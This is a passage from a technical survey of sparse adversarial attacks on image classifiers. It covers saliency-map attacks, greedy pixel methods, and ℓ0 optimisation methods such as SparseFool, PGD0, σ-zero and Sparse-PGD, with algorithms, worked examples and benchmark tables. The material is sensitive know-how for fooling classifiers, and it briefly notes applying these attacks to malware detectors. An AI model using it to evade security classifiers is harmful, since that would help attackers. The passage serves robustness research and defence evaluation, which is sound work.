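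Another problem is that small step sizes, which help most optimisers, can prevent this one from changing any feature. With step size α, the cutoff becomes $\sqrt{2\alpha\tau}$, while the gradient step is proportional to α. Dividing α by four halves the cutoff but quarters the gradient step, so an unaltered feature needs twice the derivative to move from its original value.

One remedy, called homotopy or continuation, is to solve a series of problems with gradually lighter penalties. The attacker starts with a τ so large that no feature changes, lowers it slightly, solves again from the previous result, and repeats until the classifier is wrong. Features then begin to change a few at a time, those with the largest derivatives first. Zhu and colleagues built an attack this way in 2021, and Shirian and colleagues group it with methods that try to make sparse changes less visible. But the order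 still depends on derivatives, which can poorly predict the effect of changes as large as those that hard thresholding usually keeps.

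## Choosing features by their derivatives: saliency maps

Hard thresholding takes a gradient step on all the features and keeps only the largest changes. JSMA, the saliency attack of Papernot and colleagues, instead chooses features before changing them. It scores the features by their derivatives, moves the best two to the end of their range, and scores the remaining ones again. The attack stops as soon as the network predicts the attacker's target class, which keeps the number of changed features low without any penalty on the perturbation's size.

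### The Jacobian and the two maps

The gradient of a loss has one number per feature because the loss combines all the classes into a single quantity. Papernot and colleagues keep the classes separate by using the network's Jacobian, which they call the "forward derivative". It has a row for each output and a column for each feature, and the entry $\partial F_j/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which output $j$ changes when only feature $i$ changes. For a classifier of ten digits with 784 input features, the Jacobian has 7,840 entries. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) point out that the computation it requires grows with the number of features times the number of classes, which most papers overlook. On ImageNet, that is about 150 million entries at every step.

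For a target class $t$, the attacker wants output $t$ to rise and the other outputs to fall. Two numbers per feature summarise this:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The saliency map for raising features is

$$S_i^{+} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i<0 \text{ or } b_i>0,\\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A feature gets a positive score only if raising it helps the target class and hurts the other classes taken together. The map for lowering features reverses both signs:

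$$S_i^{-} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i>0 \text{ or } b_i<0,\\ |a_i|\,b_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The saliency map depends on whether the derivatives are of the softmax probabilities or the logits. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so any gain for the target class equals the total loss for the other classes, and $b_i = -a_i$. The score is then $a_i^2$, and the second condition is redundant. Papernot and colleagues used the logits instead, because softmax produces extreme derivatives that make the map less accurate. Logits have no fixed sum, so a feature can raise the target's logit and the other logits too, and the map needs both conditions.

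### JSMA step by step

In the version for raising features, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. For every pair of available features $p$ and $q$, add up $A = a_p + a_q$ and $B = b_p + b_q$. Reject the pair unless $A > 0$ and $B < 0$.
3. Take the pair with the largest $A\,|B|$ and raise both features by 1, which always takes them to the top of their range.
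4. Remove both features from the available set.
5. Stop if the network now predicts the target class, if the attack has reached its cap on changed features, or if no features are left.

JSMA scores pairs because few single features pass both tests. Papernot and colleagues give the example of two features with $(a, b)$ values of (5, 0.1) and (−0.5, −6). The first fails because it raises the target strongly but also raises the others slightly. The second fails because it lowers the others strongly but also lowers the target slightly. Together they give $A = 4.5$ and $B = -5.9$, so the pair passes with a score of 26.55.

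The example also suggests that the tests are too strict. If the score were simply $a_i - b_i$, the two features would get 4.9 and 5.5, and neither would need to be paired with another. Most later attacks use the margin's gradient, which works in roughly this way.

Larger groups would be more forgiving still, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Even pairs are expensive:

| Images | Features | Pairs to score at the first step |
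| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | about 307,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 4.7 million |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | about 11 billion |
| ImageNet, 299 by 299 | 268,203 | about 36 billion |

Carlini and Wagner estimated the work of the pair search on the largest images at 2³⁶ per step, counting each pair in both orders. They could not run JSMA on ImageNet and recorded it as failing on every image. They found that its success dropped dramatically without the pair search.

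The pair search is necessary only with logits. With probabilities, a pair's score is $(a_p + a_q)^2$, so the best pair to raise is the two features with the largest $a_i$, which sorting finds quickly even on ImageNet.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, using 30,000 MNIST images. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, making 270,000 attempts. They capped the changes at 14.5% of the features, which allows 56 steps of two features each, or 112 features. The cap is close to the level at which participants in their human study began to misread the digits. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the features, about 32 of 784. Including failures, the average was 4.44%.

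Lowering features worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts and changing 3.62% of features in the successful ones. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels removes information that the network needs to make any confident prediction. Another probable reason is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so few features can be lowered.

The same reasoning may explain why classes 1 and 7 were the hardest targets to reach and 0, 8 and 9 the easiest, since an attack that can only add ink will have difficulty turning an 8 into a 1. The share of features with a nonzero score at the first step, which can be computed from the Jacobian before the attack changes any features, roughly matched how hard each pair of classes was.

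The 97.10% success rate depends heavily on the network. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, ran JSMA with the same cap on two versions of the same type of network. On one with 98.94% test accuracy, JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time, close to the original result. On a better-trained one with 99.49% accuracy, it succeeded 87.34% of the time and changed about 45 features on average.

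### What greedy saliency takes for granted

JSMA changes features one pair at a time and never undoes a change. It finds a small perturbation only if derivatives predict the effects of full-size changes, the effects of separate changes add up, and no early choice needs to be undone.

The first assumption is the weakest. Papernot and colleagues themselves provide a counterexample, a tiny network with two inputs trained to compute logical AND. Its output rises from 0.11 at (1, 0.37) to 0.95 at (1, 0.43), so the derivative with respect to the second input is very large between those points. Near (1, 0) it is small. They conclude that an attacker should focus on inputs with large derivatives, which makes sense if the changes are small. But JSMA raises features all the way to 1, and doing that to the second input at (1, 0) flips the output even though the derivative there is small.

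For real networks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that the derivative's prediction of the change in margin can be off by up to $\lambda C/2$ for a pixel with $C$ channels, where λ limits how fast the pixel's derivatives change across its range. This error doesn't shrink towards zero because the pixel's change isn't small, and predicted and actual changes were only weakly related on every model tested. JSMA recomputes the Jacobian after each step, which helps it choose the next pair, but it never checks whether changing the last pair helped.

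The assumption that effects add up has more support. In the same experiments, margins were close to additive at the states tested, although those tests combined only one added pixel with one removed pixel. Cases where additivity fails are easy to construct. Suppose a unit in the network outputs the larger of 0 and $p + q - 1$, where $p$ and $q$ are features that both start at 0. Raising either one alone to 1 has no effect, while raising both gives an output of 1. JSMA scores pairs of features, but it wouldn't find this pair because both derivatives are zero at the start.

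The four-feature classifier with weights (4, 2, 1, 1) and a margin of 2 shows why the last assumption matters. If its first feature can rise by only 0.2, an attack that follows the derivatives raises that feature and then has to raise the second, even though raising the second alone would have been enough. Without backtracking, the attack keeps the unnecessary first change.

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the pixels once, by the gradient at the original image, and never revises the order. In black-box attacks the gradient comes from a substitute network. For each pixel in turn, the attack tries all eight combinations of extreme channel values and keeps the one with the lowest true loss. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries. The attack therefore relies on derivatives to order the pixels but not to choose their values.

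In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, nine CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies of 48% to 69% against *GreedyPixel* at k = 20, compared with 5% to 14% against the sAA ensemble. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Wang and colleagues designed *GreedyPixel* mainly for black-box use, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. The most likely cause seems to be its fixed pixel order.

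### Better scores for the same search

Several researchers kept JSMA's greedy search and improved its saliency score. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) removes the need to choose the target class and the direction of change in advance. Its non-targeted version swaps the two maps, so that it lowers the true class's output instead of raising a target's. At each step, Maximal JSMA scores every pair of features for every class, both for raising and for lowering, and makes the single best change. It stops as soon as the classifier assigns any wrong class, and it keeps a record of past moves so that it doesn't raise a feature and then lower it again.

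They compared Maximal JSMA with ordinary JSMA on the easiest of the nine targets, with no cap on the number of changes. Both attacks succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Maximal JSMA changed 14.1 features on average and JSMA changed 17.9. On CIFAR-10, Maximal JSMA changed more, 19.1 compared with 15.5. So the extra freedom doesn't reliably give sparser perturbations, which makes sense because a greedy method's best next step need not lead to the fewest changes overall. The practical advantage of Maximal JSMA is that one run replaces nine.

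Wiyatno and Xu also tried steps of 0.1 with a limit of 0.5 on each feature's change. On MNIST, Maximal JSMA then changed 31.5 features instead of 14.9, but the mean ℓ2 size fell from 3.04 to 1.71. (The 14.9 comes from their main network, and the 14.1 above from a retrained copy.)

It remains unclear whether saliency maps should use logits or probabilities. Wiyatno and Xu found that using probabilities required changing far fewer features than using logits (17.9 against 52.0 on MNIST, and 15.5 against 42.2 on CIFAR-10). Carlini and Wagner, who chose target classes at random, found that probabilities required slightly fewer changes on MNIST (45 against 56) but many more on CIFAR-10 (110 against 58).

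The trouble with logits is that the sum $b_i$ counts every class equally, including classes that have no chance of winning. As Carlini and Wagner put it, a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15 gets rejected, although the least likely class doesn't matter. Combey and colleagues fixed this by weighting each class by its probability. Their weighted JSMA replaces $b_i$ with

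$$\sum_{j\neq t} F_j\,\frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i},$$

where $F_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and $Z_j$ its logit. The formula comes from the derivative of the target's log-probability,

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1-F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j\neq t} F_j\,\frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the first term is positive and the sum is negative, the target's probability must rise. The original tests don't guarantee that.

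Suppose four classes have probabilities 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, and the second is the target. Raising some feature changes their logits at rates of −2, 3, 0 and 5. The original map rejects the feature because the rates for the other three classes add up to 3, which is positive. Weighted by the class probabilities, they add up to −1, so the feature passes with a score of 3. Accepting it is correct because raising the feature increases the target's log-probability at a rate of about 2.5.

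Taylor JSMA uses the same weights but also multiplies each derivative by $1 - x_i$, the amount by which the feature can still increase. Ranking features by this product suits a limit on the number of features changed, so in the four-feature classifier the attack needs to raise only the second feature.

Combey and colleagues tested all three versions on the test images that their networks classified correctly, with a cap of 56 steps:

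| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST features changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 features changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

The weights account for most of the gain, and the room term adds a little more. The table probably understates the improvement in sparsity, because the averages include only successful attacks and the better attacks succeed on harder images. These attacks are also faster because they need fewer steps. Crafting examples for 1,000 MNIST images one by one took 3,964 seconds with JSMA and 2,797 with Taylor JSMA.

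The improved attacks also succeeded more often than plain JSMA after Combey and colleagues added 20,000 adversarial examples to the MNIST training set and retrained the network. Taylor JSMA's success rate fell to between 85% and 92%, and plain JSMA's to between 76% and 78%, depending on which attack had generated the added examples.

### Adding pixels, then dropping some

*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) first adds pixels to the perturbation and then removes some, dropping the assumption that early choices never need to be undone.

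In the adding stage, the attack computes the gradient of the margin at the current image and adds the unused pixel with the largest gradient to the set. When the limits on each pixel's change are tight, it adds many pixels at a time. It then takes a gradient step on all the pixels in the set, not just the new one, whereas JSMA permanently sets each feature's value when selecting it. A learned map of where changes are hard to see also influences the selection, which makes the perturbation somewhat less sparse.

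The dropping stage begins once the network misclassifies the image. The attack restores the pixel with the smallest change, then tries several sizes for the remaining perturbation. If the network is still wrong at any of these sizes, the pixel stays restored. Otherwise the attack marks it as necessary and moves on to the pixel with the next smallest change. In the four-feature example, this stage would restore the first feature, which had changed by only 0.2.

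Untargeted attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with no limit on each pixel's change, gave these results. SparseFool is the earlier attack of Modas and colleagues, which builds on the ℓ1 size:

| Attack | Mean pixels changed | Median pixels changed | Success within 10 pixels | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA | 18.51 | 13 | 42.06% | 1.192 |
| SparseFool | 17.29 | 13 | 43.10% | 0.291 |
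| GreedyFool | 5.98 | 4 | 79.30% | 0.114 |

Counting pixels instead of features favours GreedyFool over JSMA. GreedyFool may change all three channels of each pixel it selects, so its median of 4 pixels can mean up to 12 features. JSMA selects channels separately, and its median of 13 pixels means at least 13 features. Counted in features, the two might be much closer. The ImageNet comparison with SparseFool is fairer because both methods count pixels. GreedyFool's median there was 27 pixels, against 80.5 for SparseFool. JSMA was too slow to include in the ImageNet comparison.

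The clearest evidence about undoing earlier selections comes from running the attack with and without its dropping stage. On ImageNet, with each feature allowed to change by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels, the adding stage alone changed 537 pixels on average. The dropping stage cut that to 427, so about a fifth of the selected pixels had been unnecessary. This experiment left out the visibility map; including it raised the final figure to 552 pixels. The saving could be quite different with larger changes and fewer pixels.

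Dong and colleagues' attack normally moves features with larger derivatives further. In another experiment, when they used only the signs of the derivatives and moved every selected feature by the same amount, the attack needed 1,149 pixels instead of 537. For a linear classifier, moving every selected feature as far as the limit allows would be best, so the network was presumably far from linear, even for changes of at most 10 brightness levels.

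### Starting from every pixel and removing them

The ℓ0 attack of Carlini and Wagner works in the opposite direction. JSMA starts with no changed features and adds to the set, while this attack starts with every pixel allowed to change and shrinks the set:

1. Run their ℓ2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still allowed.
2. At the resulting adversarial example, compute the gradient $g$ of the attack's loss. For each allowed pixel, estimate how much its change $\delta_i$ contributes to lowering the loss, which is $-g_i\delta_i$.
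3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
4. Repeat from the solution just found until the ℓ2 attack fails, then return the last success.

Carlini and Wagner omit the minus sign from the printed contribution, which would freeze the most useful pixel, but their explanation makes clear that they mean to freeze the least useful one. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change instead, regardless of its derivative, produced perturbations that changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

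On the four-feature classifier, again with room of only 0.2 for the first feature and with the others starting at 0, the attack runs as follows:

| Round | Smallest ℓ2 change that works | Contributions to lowering the margin | Feature frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | third (tied with the fourth) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.48, 0, 0.24) | 0.8, 0.96, 0, 0.24 | fourth |
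| 3 | (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0) | 0.8, 1.2, 0, 0 | first |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 2, 0, 0 | second, after which the attack fails |

It ends with one changed feature, the best possible result. An attack that follows the derivatives upwards needs two.

Removing pixels probably has two advantages over adding them. In the early rounds the changes are spread thinly, so each frozen pixel has changed only slightly and its derivative predicts the effect of restoring it fairly well. The remaining pixels also readjust after every round, so the attack doesn't have to fix their values early. But the attack is still greedy, because a frozen pixel stays frozen. Carlini and Wagner describe the final set as minimal but possibly not minimum, meaning a smaller set might exist.

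They compared their attack with both versions of JSMA on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. These are the mean ℓ0 sizes:

| Attack | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random target | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10, easiest target | CIFAR-10, random target | CIFAR-10, hardest target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
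| JSMA, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |

Every attack succeeded every time, except JSMA with logits on the hardest MNIST targets, which succeeded 98% of the time. The removal attack needed between a tenth and half as many changes as JSMA, and the gap widened as the task got harder. On ImageNet, it changed an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels in untargeted attacks, 410 for random targets and 5,200 for the hardest targets.

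The random-target result also compares well with GreedyFool, which reached the chosen class within 400 pixels on only 43.63% of ImageNet images, so its median pixel count must have been above 400. The removal attack's median was probably below its mean of 410, since a few very hard images usually raise such a mean. Both experiments attacked an Inception v3 network, but they used different images.

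However, Carlini and Wagner reported that the removal attack was 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, after they had sped JSMA up by a factor of 50. Combey and colleagues found a much larger difference on CIFAR-10, where generating nine adversarial examples for one image took about an hour and a half with the removal attack and 100 seconds with their own attacks.

Their untargeted test on 1,000 photographs of German traffic signs shows the trade-off:

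| Attack | Success rate | Features changed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 1 hour |
| Non-targeted Taylor JSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 11 minutes |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 2.1 hours |
| Maximal JSMA with weights | 99.37% | 15.52 | 1.8 hours |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.81% | 13.56 | 72 hours |

A developer who wants to generate many adversarial examples may well prefer the faster attack because of the time it saves, even though it changes two more features per image. The slower attack is better for measuring how few changes are enough to fool a network.

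A weak attack can make a defence look effective, as happened with defensive distillation. The defence appeared to cut the success rate of saliency attacks on MNIST from about 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation at a temperature of 100 made the logits roughly 100 times larger, so the softmax probabilities became almost exactly 0 or 1 and their derivatives rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A saliency map built on those probabilities therefore cannot rank the features. The removal attack uses logits and still succeeded on every image, changing an average of 19 pixels on MNIST, compared with 16 without distillation, and 15 on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.

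Researchers disagree on whether JSMA with logits also breaks distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner found that it failed, which they attribute to the larger logits magnifying the flaws of the attack's unweighted sum over classes. Wiyatno and Xu found that it succeeded on 100% of images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They set no cap and counted only the easiest target for each image, which may explain part of the disagreement.

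### Features that are not pixels

A classifier of software or network traffic may take yes-or-no features coded as 0 or 1. Every change then has size 1, so a perturbation's ℓ1 size equals its ℓ0 size, the number of changed features. Its ℓ2 size is the square root of that number, and its ℓ∞ size is always 1. The number of changed features is the natural measure of the attacker's effort. Papernot and colleagues expected their reduction in this number to matter most for inputs such as malware, which are harder to alter than images, but they tested only digits.

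JSMA suits yes-or-no features in one respect, because it already makes only full-size changes. But a derivative describes the effect of a fractional change, which is impossible for these features, so the assumption that derivatives predict the effect of full changes is least reliable here.

Carlini and Wagner note that altered malware must remain malicious to be of any use to the attacker, so some features have to stay as they are. A saliency attack can respect that by leaving those features out of the available set. The ℓ0 size also gives every edit the same cost. Work on spam filters that predates the attacks on deep networks was more general. Yuan and colleagues describe a model by Dalvi and co-authors in which the attacker and the classifier play a game and both take costs into account.

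Sheatsley and colleagues tested how well attacks perform across different kinds of data. They split known attacks, including JSMA, into interchangeable parts, such as the loss, the saliency map and the optimiser, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these on seven datasets, with and without adversarial training, and compared each attack with the best result any of them achieved at each budget. The best attack depended strongly on the type of data, how the budget was measured, and whether the model had adversarial training. JSMA's record on handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence about how it would do against a classifier of software or network traffic.

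## Optimising the number of changed pixels directly

JSMA and its successors keep the number of changed pixels low by picking features a few at a time. The attacks in this section target the count directly. Because the count has no useful gradient, they modify the problem so that gradient methods can be applied. SparseFool replaces the count with the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation. PGD0 takes ordinary gradient steps and, after each one, keeps the changes to only k pixels. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation, and Sparse-PGD scores every pixel and changes the k pixels with the highest scores. ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity), published in 2025, extends the smooth approximation to blocks of pixels.

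| Attack | Task | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SparseFool | smallest change | features, through their ℓ1 size |
| PGD0 | success within a budget | pixels |
| σ-zero | smallest change | features |
| Sparse-PGD | success within a budget | pixels, or groups of pixels |
| ATOS | smallest change | features, pixels or groups of pixels |

### SparseFool: a plane in place of the boundary

At each iteration, Modas and colleagues solve

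$$\min_{r}\|r\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad w^{\top}(x+r-x_B)=0 \;\text{ and }\; x+r\in[0,1]^d.$$

Here $x$ is the current image, $r$ is the change to add to it, and $x_B$ is a nearby point on the decision boundary, found with DeepFool, an older attack that minimises the ℓ2 size of the change. The vector $w$ is the gradient at $x_B$ of the wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit, so it points straight across the boundary. The first condition puts the new image on the plane through $x_B$ perpendicular to $w$.

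SparseFool reaches the plane by changing one feature at a time. Each step picks the feature with the largest $|w_i|$ among those not yet changed, changes it by $|w^{\top}(x-x_B)|/|w_i|$, and clips it to the box.

The four-feature classifier has weights (4, 2, 1, 1) and margin 2. Its first feature can rise by only 0.2, and the others start at 0. One iteration gives (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0), as before. The attack can also target a point past the boundary, $x+\lambda(x_B-x)$ with λ above 1. With λ = 3, the target is three times as far away, and all four features change. Modas and colleagues used λ = 1 on MNIST and λ = 3 on CIFAR-10.

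SparseFool fooled 99.93% of MNIST images and every CIFAR-10 image. It changed a median of 1.66% of the pixels on MNIST (about 13), and 1.07% and 1.27% on two CIFAR-10 networks (11 and 13). On three ImageNet networks with 224 by 224 pixel inputs, the median was 0.18% to 0.29%, or about 90 to 146 pixels. An attack took under a second on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 5 to 10 seconds on ImageNet images. As a control, Modas and colleagues set the same number of randomly chosen values to black or white, which fooled the ImageNet networks only 10% to 18% of the time.

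These perturbations are noticeably larger than the smallest possible. The one-pixel attack, allowed to add pixels until it succeeded, needed a median of only about 2 pixels on CIFAR-10, though it took 100 to 170 seconds per image. The plane is accurate only close to the boundary, and Modas and colleagues accept the resulting larger perturbations in exchange for speed.

### PGD0: a dense step, then a cut

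PGD0, from the same 2019 paper as CornerSearch, fixes k in advance and tries to raise the loss $L$. From the current image $x^{(n)}$, Croce and Hein take a step on all features at once,

$$z = x^{(n)} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla L(x^{(n)})}{\|\nabla L(x^{(n)})\|_1},$$

and then cut the result back to k pixels by hard thresholding. With $z^*$ as $z$ clipped to the box, the gain that ranks pixel $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{c}(z_{ic}-x_{0,ic})^2 - \sum_{c}(z_{ic}-z^*_{ic})^2,$$

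where $c$ runs over the colour channels. The top k pixels take their values from $z^*$.

The step size η is the total absolute change in one step, and it affects which pixels win. Suppose k = 1 in the example above:

| η | Proposed changes | Gains | Image after the cut | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | (0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.04, 0.01, 0.0025, 0.0025 | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1.2 |
| 8 | (4, 2, 1, 1) | 1.56, 3, 1, 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |

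With the small step, the attack picks the feature with the largest derivative and keeps choosing it. At the next iteration the first feature starts from 0.2 while the second starts again from 0, so the first feature's lead grows. The large step finds the better feature. If a step far overshoots the box, the gain is roughly twice the product of the step and the room the feature has to move. Ranking features by this gain suits a limit on the number of changed features.

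Researchers have used large steps. For CIFAR-10, *Sparse-RS* sets η to half the number of features, so the average feature would move by 0.5 before the cut. Even so, *Sparse-PGD* describes PGD0 as very likely to get trapped in local maxima.

Croce and Hein ran PGD0 for 20 iterations with ten random restarts. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network at k = 10, it reduced robust accuracy to 7.0%, compared with 57.0% for SparseFool and 2.2% for CornerSearch, their black-box attack. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, PGD0 did worst of the three. With 100 pixels it succeeded on 39.3% of images, against 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch. Running PGD0 for one value of k took 0.19 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 13 seconds on ImageNet, where CornerSearch took 953 seconds.

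### σ-zero: a smooth count and a moving threshold

Cinà and colleagues replace the number of changed features with

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta,\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}.$$

Each feature contributes a number between 0 and 1. Plotted against the size of the change, the contribution is a smooth valley that touches 0 at zero change and levels off towards 1 on both sides. It reaches one half where the change equals $\sqrt\sigma$. As σ falls, the valley narrows to a slit, and in the limit only an exact zero contributes nothing, as in the true count. For the perturbation (0.5, 0.1, 0.01, 0), which changes three features:

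| σ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | Smooth count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.962 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.00001 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0 | 2.91 |

A very small σ would bring back the original difficulty by making the function flat almost everywhere. Cinà and colleagues use σ = 0.001, which gives a slope of 16.5 for a change of 0.01, 1.65 for 0.1 and 0.016 for 0.5. The smooth count therefore pushes small changes strongly towards zero and has little effect on large ones, whereas an ℓ1 penalty pushes both equally.

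The attack minimises the smooth count divided by $d$, plus a loss equal to the margin plus 1 while the classifier is right and 0 once it is wrong. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of this sum and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Move $\delta$ against it by the step size η, which starts at 1 and decays, and clip the image to the box.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
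4. Raise τ by 0.01η if the classifier is now wrong, and lower it by the same amount if not.
5. Keep the perturbation if it fools the classifier with fewer changes than the best so far.

In two iterations on the four-feature classifier, the loss determines the first update and the count determines the second. Suppose all four features start at 0 and can rise to 1. The first scaled gradient gives changes of (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the threshold removes the last two. The margin is now −3, so the loss is zero and only the count has a gradient. Its slope is 0.002 for the first feature and 0.016 for the second. Scaling turns these into 0.13 and 1, so the first change falls to about 0.87 and the second to zero. Only the first feature is still changed, and the margin is −1.5, which no other single feature could have made negative.

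Because σ-zero scales its gradient, it also needs no weight to balance the loss against the number of changed pixels, whereas EAD has to find one by binary search. Once the classifier is wrong, the gradient of the pixel count is scaled up to a full-sized step, however small it was.

The threshold contributes more to the attack's sparsity than the smooth count does. Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack and ran it on a CIFAR-10 network. It changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 features with the threshold and more than 3,000 without it, most of them by tiny amounts.

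Their main experiment gives every attack 1,000 iterations and the same kind of task, an untargeted attack with the fewest changed features. The competitors include EAD, the ℓ0 version of FMN and the boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues. These are median numbers of changed features, with running times per image:

| Network | σ-zero | FMN | Boundary attack | EAD | σ-zero, seconds | Boundary attack, seconds |
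| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 16 | 29 | 19 | 49 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 changes | 32 | 52 | 34 | 800 | 0.43 | 5.28 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 5 | 12 | 7 | 460 | 1.18 | 231.67 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 23 | 58 | 31 | 572 | 5.72 | 178.06 |

The boundary attack changes nearly as few features as σ-zero but takes up to two hundred times as long. FMN is about as fast as σ-zero but changes roughly twice as many features. EAD's results confirm that a perturbation with a small ℓ1 norm can still change many features. Images that the network already misclassifies count as zero changes, which lowers the medians, especially on ImageNet.

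SparseFool's result in this comparison is hard to believe. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it succeeded on only 58% of images, with a median of 3,072 changed features, which is all of them. Modas and colleagues reported success on every image by changing about 1% of the pixels, though on undefended networks. A fault in the implementation or its settings seems more likely than a failure of the method.

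### Sparse-PGD: separate values and positions

PGD0 decides where to change the image and by how much in a single step. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, split the two decisions by writing the perturbation as

$$\delta = p\odot m,\qquad m\in\{0,1\}^{N},\quad \|m\|_0\le k,$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels, $p$ holds a proposed change for every feature, and the mask $m$ switches each pixel on or off. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The values $p$ are easy to optimise, because each has only the box to respect. They move by a fixed step α in the direction given by the sign of the gradient.

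The mask is harder, since a 0 cannot become a 1 gradually. The attack therefore keeps a continuous score $\tilde m_i$ for each pixel and switches on the k pixels with the highest scores. Writing $s$ for the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the score moves along

$$g_{\tilde m}=\nabla_\delta L\odot p\odot s'(\tilde m),$$

summed over a pixel's colour channels and scaled to length β. The formula comes from pretending that the mask is $s(\tilde m)$ and ignoring the rounding to 0 or 1. A pixel's score rises when its proposed change would raise the loss, even if the pixel is currently off.

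Zhong and colleagues use two gradients to update the values. The projected gradient is $\nabla_\delta L\odot m$, which is zero for every pixel that is off. The unprojected gradient is $\nabla_\delta L\odot s(\tilde m)$, which is generally nonzero everywhere. Since the attack uses only the gradient's sign and the sigmoid is always positive, the unprojected version updates the proposed values of all pixels, whether on or off.

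This can decide whether the attack succeeds. Take the four-feature classifier again, with k = 1 and every feature free to rise from 0 to 1. Start with proposed values (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and scores (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0), so that the second feature is on, and use steps of α = 0.25 and β = 0.5:

| | Scores of the first two features | Their proposed values | Feature switched on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
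| Start | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.40 | second |
| Projected, after 1 iteration | 0.42, 0.52 | 0.20, 0.65 | second |
| Projected, after 2 iterations | 0.67, 0.92 | 0.20, 0.90 | second |
| Unprojected, after 1 iteration | 0.42, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.65 | second |
| Unprojected, after 2 iterations | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.70, 0.90 | first |

With the unprojected gradient, the first feature's value grows while it is off, its score overtakes the second's, and the margin drops to −0.8. With the projected gradient, the first feature keeps its poor starting value of 0.2, and the second feature scores higher. Raising the second feature to 1 only brings the margin to zero, so the attack is stuck.

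The attack often gets stuck because the mask changes only when the order of the scores changes, and small updates often don't change it. If the mask stays the same for three iterations and the classifier still labels the image correctly, the attack draws all the scores again at random. In the example, a redraw that switches on the first feature would soon lead to success. The projected gradient has the advantage of refining the current choice of pixels while leaving the values of unselected pixels alone. Zhong and colleagues run both versions because each finds perturbations that the other misses.

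They tested up to 10,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 with a budget of k = 20. The entries are robust accuracies in per cent for one network of each kind:

| Network trained against | SparseFool | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ changes | 52.6 | 25.2 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
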